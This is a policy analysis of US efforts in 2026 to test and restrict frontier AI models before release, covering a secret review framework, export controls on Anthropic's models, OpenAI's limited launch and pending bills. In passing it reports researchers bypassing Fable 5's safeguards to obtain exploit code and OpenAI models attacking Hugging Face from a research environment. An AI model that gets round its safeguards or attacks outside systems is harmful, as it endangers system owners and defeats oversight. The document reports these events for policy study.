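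Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan that the exclusion could hurt them, because custommight choose closed models that looked "government-approved". They were also unsure whether they could submit their own models voluntarily. Others thought that lighter treatment would help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. On the present evidence, the exclusion does not pass the test for industry influence. It may also be temporary, because sources told Mitchell that officials were considering adding open models later.

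### The dispute over secrecy

Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the framework only to participating companies. An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Mitchell reported that defenders of the decision also cited national security and said the framework was likely to change.

Security is a convincing reason to keep the benchmark secret. If officials published the threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and hostile governments would learn which abilities the NSA worries about. Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing who conducts a review or how a company can object to its result. The argument against publishing the framework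 because it will change is weaker still, since agencies can revise a published document.

The objections came from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that rules for protecting the public do not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted oversight placed in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, expected the secret process to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

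Smaller developers complained that they could not judge whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not read. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not take part. Nolan found that smaller labs also feared the framework would strengthen the largest closed developers. Mitchell's sources said that even some of the companies in the meetings felt officials had given them little guidance.

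Large companies could benefit from this secrecy, but there is no documented request for it. Around the time of the meeting, Chris Lehane of OpenAI publicly called for a "clear, credible, national framework" with "defined criteria, timelines" and a process for quick deployment. He was asking for predictable rules, not public ones. But the framework left its main terms undefined, so a company that wanted defined criteria had little reason to be pleased with it.

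### What the lawsuit has revealed

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) accuses the executive branch of deciding which models companies may release, "when, and to whom", almost entirely in secret. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group wants to know the framework's contents and legal basis.

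*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government had handed over 132 pages of records by mid-September, which disclosed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of document, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. The office provided an index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI incidents and lawsuits, summarises the index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

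The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under a national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Using that exemption seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or may consider only parts of it classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

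Another 28 records are messages to AI labs, dated June 25 to September 17, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest was sent five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already approving partners while still negotiating the rules with the companies. The government wants to keep the names secret because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. This suggests that companies propose partners from their own customers and officials then approve them. If so, the leading developers have considerable influence over who gets early access, regardless of what they contributed to the framework's text.

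The remaining record is a draft of the executive order dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing. It includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and the government cites it as the record on the scheme's legal authority. The draft might also show whether officials had shortened the 90-day window by then or did so only in the final talks that Sacks joined.

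## Can a voluntary scheme become compulsory without a new law?

The Trump administration set up its voluntary review in June 2026 with an order stating that nothing in the review section authorised compulsory licensing. But a president has other ways to compel AI companies without going to Congress. The government can use its broad powers under existing emergency and trade laws, set terms as a customer, or make requests that companies would find risky to refuse. Since 2023 it has used all three against AI developers, though not always to obtain tests.

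### The reporting duty of 2023

On October 30, 2023, three months after the first companies accepted the White House commitments, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on an emergency power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until officials set a better definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological.

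Under the voluntary commitments, companies had agreed to share information only "as appropriate". Biden made sharing compulsory, but he did not require any company to submit a model, wait for approval or fix a fault. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, developers had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so those that ran fewer tests had less to report.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending a reporting duty that had lasted less than 15 months. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that Trump's 2026 order is a sturdier basis for reviewing models because it provides for a government benchmark of what a model can do. The benchmark may be a sturdier way to measure models,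 but unlike Biden's order, Trump's imposes no legal duty on developers.

### How Commerce took two models off the market

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

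Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

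The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, described it as grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It did not address the alleged refusal in its June 12 statement or in its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

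In that account, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws when it tested them. It said every model it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, had also reproduced the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and cited them in its own defence. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought better of the safeguards than the Commerce Department's order implied.

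Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The government did not lift its controls on Fable 5 until June 30. Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1 but was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

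In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, DW reported, citing a letter from Lutnick seen by Reuters. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. It promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the testers, and provide computing power for government research.

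Some of these promises built on work that Anthropic already did with the government, and no statute requires the company to keep them. But Anthropic made them while the Commerce Department was keeping the company's best public product off the market. The executive order had given officials no way to demand such cooperation. They obtained it in under three weeks by using export controls.

### Is access to a model an export?

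*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it send a company a letter, effective immediately, requiring a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

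Both grounds depend on treating use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, with no transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

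A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic releases technology to each user. The department's best reply is probably that users can copy the model through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

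The order's scope is also hard to defend. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order covered nationals of every foreign country, even allies.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic and called the authority "plausible". He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. He wrote this on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

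### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned an open launch, but officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI accepted the limits because it saw them as the quickest way to a broad release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

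OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On July 8 the administration cleared the model for broad release.

No published order required any of this, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. In principle, OpenAI could have launched on June 26 as planned, but it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw a model after that competitor reportedly turned down a similar request.

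OpenAI began cooperating before June 12, according to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But that fear may explain why the company accepted much tighter limits than it had expected. This is hard to prove, because a company in this position has little to gain from saying publicly that officials frightened it.

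### Is this de facto licensing?

Under de facto licensing, companies need the government's consent to release a model although no law requires it. *What Should Be Done*, a post published on June 26, 2026, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that events at Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed its writer's prediction of this outcome, made when Trump signed the executive order. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

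*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps amount to one: the government forced two models off the market, limited the launch of a third, decided when that launch could widen, and kept its review framework secret. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, used the same label in Lawfare in October, so the two pieces count as one person's judgement. Others reached the same conclusion independently, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. Lee thought GPT-5.6 had settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

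Protect Democracy's lawsuit revealed the government's messages approving early users, which also support this argument. The messages run from June 25, the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, to September 17, more than two months after both companies had returned to general release.

There are also good reasons not to call this licensing. The executive order expressly rules out reading its review section as a licensing requirement, and no American law requires developers in general to submit their models to the federal government. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 without a permit, and the government intervened only afterwards. A licensing system normally has an application, criteria and a decision, and none of these existed in June. Rozenshtein also relayed a report that the administration had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

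However, the lack of criteria is a weak defence, because companies may be more cautious if they cannot tell what will provoke the government. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and after customers had started to rely on the model. The disclaimer does not settle the matter either, since Lutnick relied on export law rather than the order.

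The stronger objection to calling the scheme "de facto licensing" is that developers have no general duty to submit models for review. The government is known to have blocked or limited the general release of models from only two companies, between June 12 and July 8. As far as the government has described them, its later messages concern early users, not general release, and the August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June and early July, but it is not yet established for the industry as a whole. It would be tested if a developer released a model above the classified threshold without offering it for review. If the government did nothing, the scheme would look voluntary again. In September, Sam Altman said that the review of Astra was optional but that "of course" OpenAI took part, which suggests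 that the leading companies do not want to be the first to release such a model without review.

Supporters of licensing have also objected to what happened. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had asked Congress to give the government legal power to block dangerous models. In its June 12 statement, it repeated that the government should have that power, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the action against it did not meet that standard. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". It objects mainly that officials could use the same discretion to reward friends or punish critics without outsiders knowing.

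### Did earlier cooperation help or hurt the companies?

Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for almost two years. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, American officials, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company still received an order three days after the launch.

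There is also no good evidence that the voluntary tests gave officials the means to act. According to published accounts, the order stemmed from Amazon's report of a weakness in a model already on sale. Any capable customer might have found the same weakness. Cooperation may have helped Anthropic afterwards, because CAISI already knew the old safeguards and could compare them with the new ones. Lutnick also credited the company's engagement with "significant progress" when he eased the controls.

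Officials could restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch because OpenAI had shown them what the model could do and told them when it would launch. If OpenAI had shared nothing, officials could still have acted after the launch, as they did with Fable 5, and that would have disrupted far more customers. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to release GPT-5.6 broadly, while Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks.

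These two cases can't show whether cooperation leads to better treatment, because Anthropic had also been in open conflict with the Department of War since February. Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. OpenAI may have fared better because it cooperated more fully, because it was on better terms with the administration, or because officials had learned from the first case. The events do show that refusing to share a model gives a company little protection, since the government can act on what it learns once the model is public.

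### Testing as a condition of sale

Purchasing rules could make testing compulsory less visibly. An agency could specify in its contracts that it will buy only models CAISI has evaluated, and require its contractors to use only those models in their government work. A developer could still refuse testing, but it would lose those sales. OpenAI's June blueprint includes a looser rule of this kind.

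If such a rule let a company get its evaluation at any time before the sale, the model might already have been on the public market for months when it was tested. To get testing before release, the government would have to make early access a condition of later contracts. It would also have to decide whether a model must pass the test or only take it. Taking the test would be enough to give agencies information, but requiring a pass would also let CAISI block a model from federal contracts.

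Direct sales to the government give it limited leverage over the largest developers. Anthropic's agreement with the Department of War would have brought in less per year than 0.2% of the company's annualized revenue as of August 2026. The government has much more influence through its contractors, which include cloud providers and many large companies that also buy AI for their non-government work.

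The administration has already tried to use that influence, though for a different purpose. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the government's record justifying these actions "slim". The dispute grew out of negotiations over a contract for classified systems, not a refusal to be tested, according to the Center for American Progress. But a developer would find it very hard to refuse a testing rule with the same reach, because it would lose its contractor customers' private business as well as their government work.

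### What a company could argue in court

A company's chances in court would depend on how the government had applied the pressure. A company challenging an export order like the one of June 12 would most naturally argue that the department exceeded its powers because access to a model is not an export. Such a challenge is harder than usual because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company would probably have to show that officials went clearly beyond what Congress allowed or that they violated the Constitution.

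The constitutional argument is likely to involve free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. If officials singled out a developer, it could also argue that they were retaliating against it for its public positions. Anthropic could make that argument more easily than most developers because of its history with the Pentagon.

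Purchasing rules have a stronger legal basis, because a customer can ordinarily decide what to buy. Presidents set government-wide purchasing policy under a 1949 law meant to make federal buying economical and efficient. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts found that this law did not let President Biden require contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19, though a fourth disagreed. A rule about testing the AI that an agency is buying is much more closely related to the purchase than the vaccination rule was. A ban that extended to contractors' private business would be easier to challenge.

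Anthropic complied with the June 12 order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada and had been using Fable 5, asked a judge in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). A week later the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, so it could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls.

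Before the order, Just Security had predicted that courts would stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. That may still be right about a formal system. But in June the government applied an existing statute to one company and reached a settlement before a judge was likely to rule. A developer whose main product is offline loses customers every day, so it has a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win.

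A request like the one to OpenAI is the hardest to challenge. The Constitution bars officials from coercing a company into giving up protected speech, but the company would have to prove that the request carried a threat and that releasing a model counts as speech. It would also have to sue the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release. OpenAI had publicly called its participation voluntary, and the government could cite that statement in court.

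## What have Congress and the UK Parliament done about compulsory testing?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing. The British government promised binding rules in 2024, but two years later its AI Security Institute still had no regulatory powers. Meanwhile, voluntary commitments kept growing, and the broadest recent American one came while some of its signatories were asking Congress for a law.

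### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both accepted the 2023 White House commitments, were not on the list.

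The document makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* summarises its four points:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
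- An internal team with real authority checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice.

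The first point improves on the 2023 commitments, which concentrated on testing models before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a research environment, so a check just before public launch would have come too late. But none of the four points gives government testers a role, and each company can apparently choose its own auditor, so the Joint Commitment is weaker than the CAISI agreements on who does the testing. The published summaries also mention no safety standard that a model must meet and no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

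The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although CAISI was already testing them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused AI, but that would not help much if a model caused harm without anyone telling it to.

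The White House's SI Force (the administration prefers the term "Super Intelligence") has since set a deadline for the commitment on auditors. It told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company names an auditor in time, but the Joint Commitment sets no penalty for a company that doesn't.

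### What the signatories had asked Congress for

OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory requirements twenty days before Brockman signed the Joint Commitment for the company, and Anthropic had asked in June for a legal power to block dangerous models. The commitment includes the outside auditors both companies wanted, but not the compulsory government tests before release that OpenAI wanted or the blocking power that Anthropic wanted.

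A company can accept a voluntary commitment while it waits for a law, so signing was not necessarily a retreat. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. The Joint Commitment also departed less from the known preferences of some other signatories, such as Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, took the companies' requests for regulation at face value. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), published on September 13, he was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". He particularly liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but thought only legislation could make every company accept them. The Joint Commitment places only a moral obligation on its six signatories and none on other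 companies.

### Did the Joint Commitment forestall a law?

Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed the agreement, according to Duball, who called it a stopgap. Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, said advances in the technology and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House AI task force report. However, Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering turning the agreement into laws or regulations. Duball and Open Magazine could both be right if the White House would accept a law that closely followed the Joint Commitment but not a stricter one.

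AI bills had already stalled in Congress before the Joint Commitment of September 29. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The commitment can't explain that delay, and legislators kept writing bills after it. A week later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (*Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). By early December, members had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

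Passing a bill is much harder than proposing one, though, because it needs floor time and usually the president's signature. The Joint Commitment gave reluctant leaders a reason to wait. It may have reduced the pressure on them, but there is no evidence that it stopped a bill that was about to pass. Some opponents of heavy regulation saw it as an alternative to government rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation that was "in many ways a positive step".

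A weak law could delay stronger rules for longer than a voluntary commitment would. Hashim feared that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October could "slam shut" the opportunity for legislation. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also displace state laws on frontier safety, which the Joint Commitment leaves in place, so only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

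Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, added that evaluators who could certify themselves would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did credit Anthropic's draft with covering company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the leading House bill does. These provisions make it harder to see the draft as just an attempt to avoid regulation.

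### What Congress had done before 2026

Congress used the defence authorisation act of December 2025 to require intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the safety, effectiveness and fairness of their AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the act requires similar testing standards for publicly available models, such as ChatGPT, when these agencies use them. These duties fall on the agencies, so they don't affect a developer that sells the agencies nothing. Tech Policy Press called the act's guardrails "very limited".

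A few months earlier, in September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a much stricter proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to submit their most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The requirement would apply to any developer whose systems passed a set level of computing power. The bill did not become law, but compulsory government testing had support from both parties well before Mythos and the Hugging Face attack.

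### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

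OpenAI published its blueprint two days before the draft, and Anthropic published its framework six days after it. Neither document is likely to have shaped a draft that long, though the companies may have talked to its sponsors privately.

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the part of the draft on the Commerce Department and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

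The July bill has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also follow a published safety framework and have an annual audit. In the top tier, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must each hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

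A developer has to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A new company that spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $1 billion would need an annual audit but not an IVO, even if its model were the most capable in the world. Anthropic's June framework would cover such a company because it requires meeting only one of the two thresholds.

The IVO would have access to unredacted records and judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This would be hard for a private assessor to judge, and a developer could justify considerable danger by predicting large enough benefits, such as new medicines.

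An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and a final order could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day.

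The Secretary could therefore act first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have required a court order.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, so he could have argued that he was acting on different grounds.

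### The three bills in December

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Trahan's fellow Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act on December 3. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

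| | FRONTIER Act, updated | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan; Obernolte not formally on the new version | Schiff | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Can release be blocked? | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Yes; every advanced model needs approval first | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
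| Binding federal safety standards | None | A licensing system | Set by government |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR would go furthest in making release depend on the government's consent. Hashim and colleagues argue that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A statute could at least specify what companies must show to get approval, which nobody could tell OpenAI or Anthropic in June.

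The SAFE AI Act has the strictest testing requirements. Its evaluators would examine models before internal use as well as before public release. That would close a gap in the voluntary system, which concentrates on public release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

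The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, the opposite of the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI backed. Its main weakness is that most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

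The companies' positions on each bill are less clear. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes researchers, think tanks and advocacy groups in favour of the July version, but no AI developer. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention any company's support either, though neither omission proves that companies oppose the bills.

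OpenAI's blueprint matches the SAFE AI Act on government testing, but OpenAI opposes compulsory approval, which is central to MONITOR. Anthropic's June framework is closest to FRONTIER, though by October the company wanted a court to decide whether to stop a model. All three bills would give the government more power than either company's most recent detailed plan would.

### Federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

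The most disputed part of the federal debate has been whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, while OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state rules. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

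Republican leaders tried again that autumn, seeking to add preemption to the defence authorisation act, but the act passed without it. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Tech Policy Press published an article predicting that this one would be "DOA in Court".

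The Great American AI Act offered a narrower version, which would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years but left states free to regulate how people use models, Roll Call (2026) reported. California, New York and Illinois would have lost their frontier safety laws, and California would also have lost its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

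In the July FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan limited preemption to the subjects the federal law would cover: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The bill would still have displaced the three state safety laws, but according to its summary, it would have expressly preserved laws protecting children, general laws such as consumer protection, and states' rules for their own purchases of AI.

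That change resembles the narrow preemption that Anthropic had asked for in June, between the two drafts. But Public Knowledge, a consumer group, wanted much the same. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause was too broad, and endorsed the July bill after the sponsors rewrote the clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* presents the rewrite as a response to the group's criticism. The office may be flattering a useful ally, but its account is still better evidence for Public Knowledge's influence than for Anthropic's.

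The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, supported the July bill but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. By December, none of the three bills would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". OpenAI had asked for preemption of state laws in its blueprint and Anthropic had included it in its October draft, so Congress was moving away from both companies' position.

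### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic now spend much more on federal lobbying than they did in 2023. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's total rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to just over $3 million. Meta reported more than $26 million in 2025. These disclosures cover every subject a company lobbies on, including tax, chips and contracts, so they don't show how much it spent lobbying on testing.

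The political funds are larger and support opposing policies. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, began with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others. It supports one national framework in place of separate state laws. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025, according to its federal filings. He gave the money personally, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's official position, but he also signed the Joint Commitment for the company.

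In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws without a strong federal standard. Critics thought the company's October draft would do roughly what the group opposes, which would put the draft at odds with the donation.

The spending shows how much both sides care about the outcome, but it doesn't show that money has changed a vote on testing. In the clearest case so far, several of the largest technology companies supported the proposed ten-year ban on state laws, and it was defeated 99 to 1.

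### Why Congress has not passed a law

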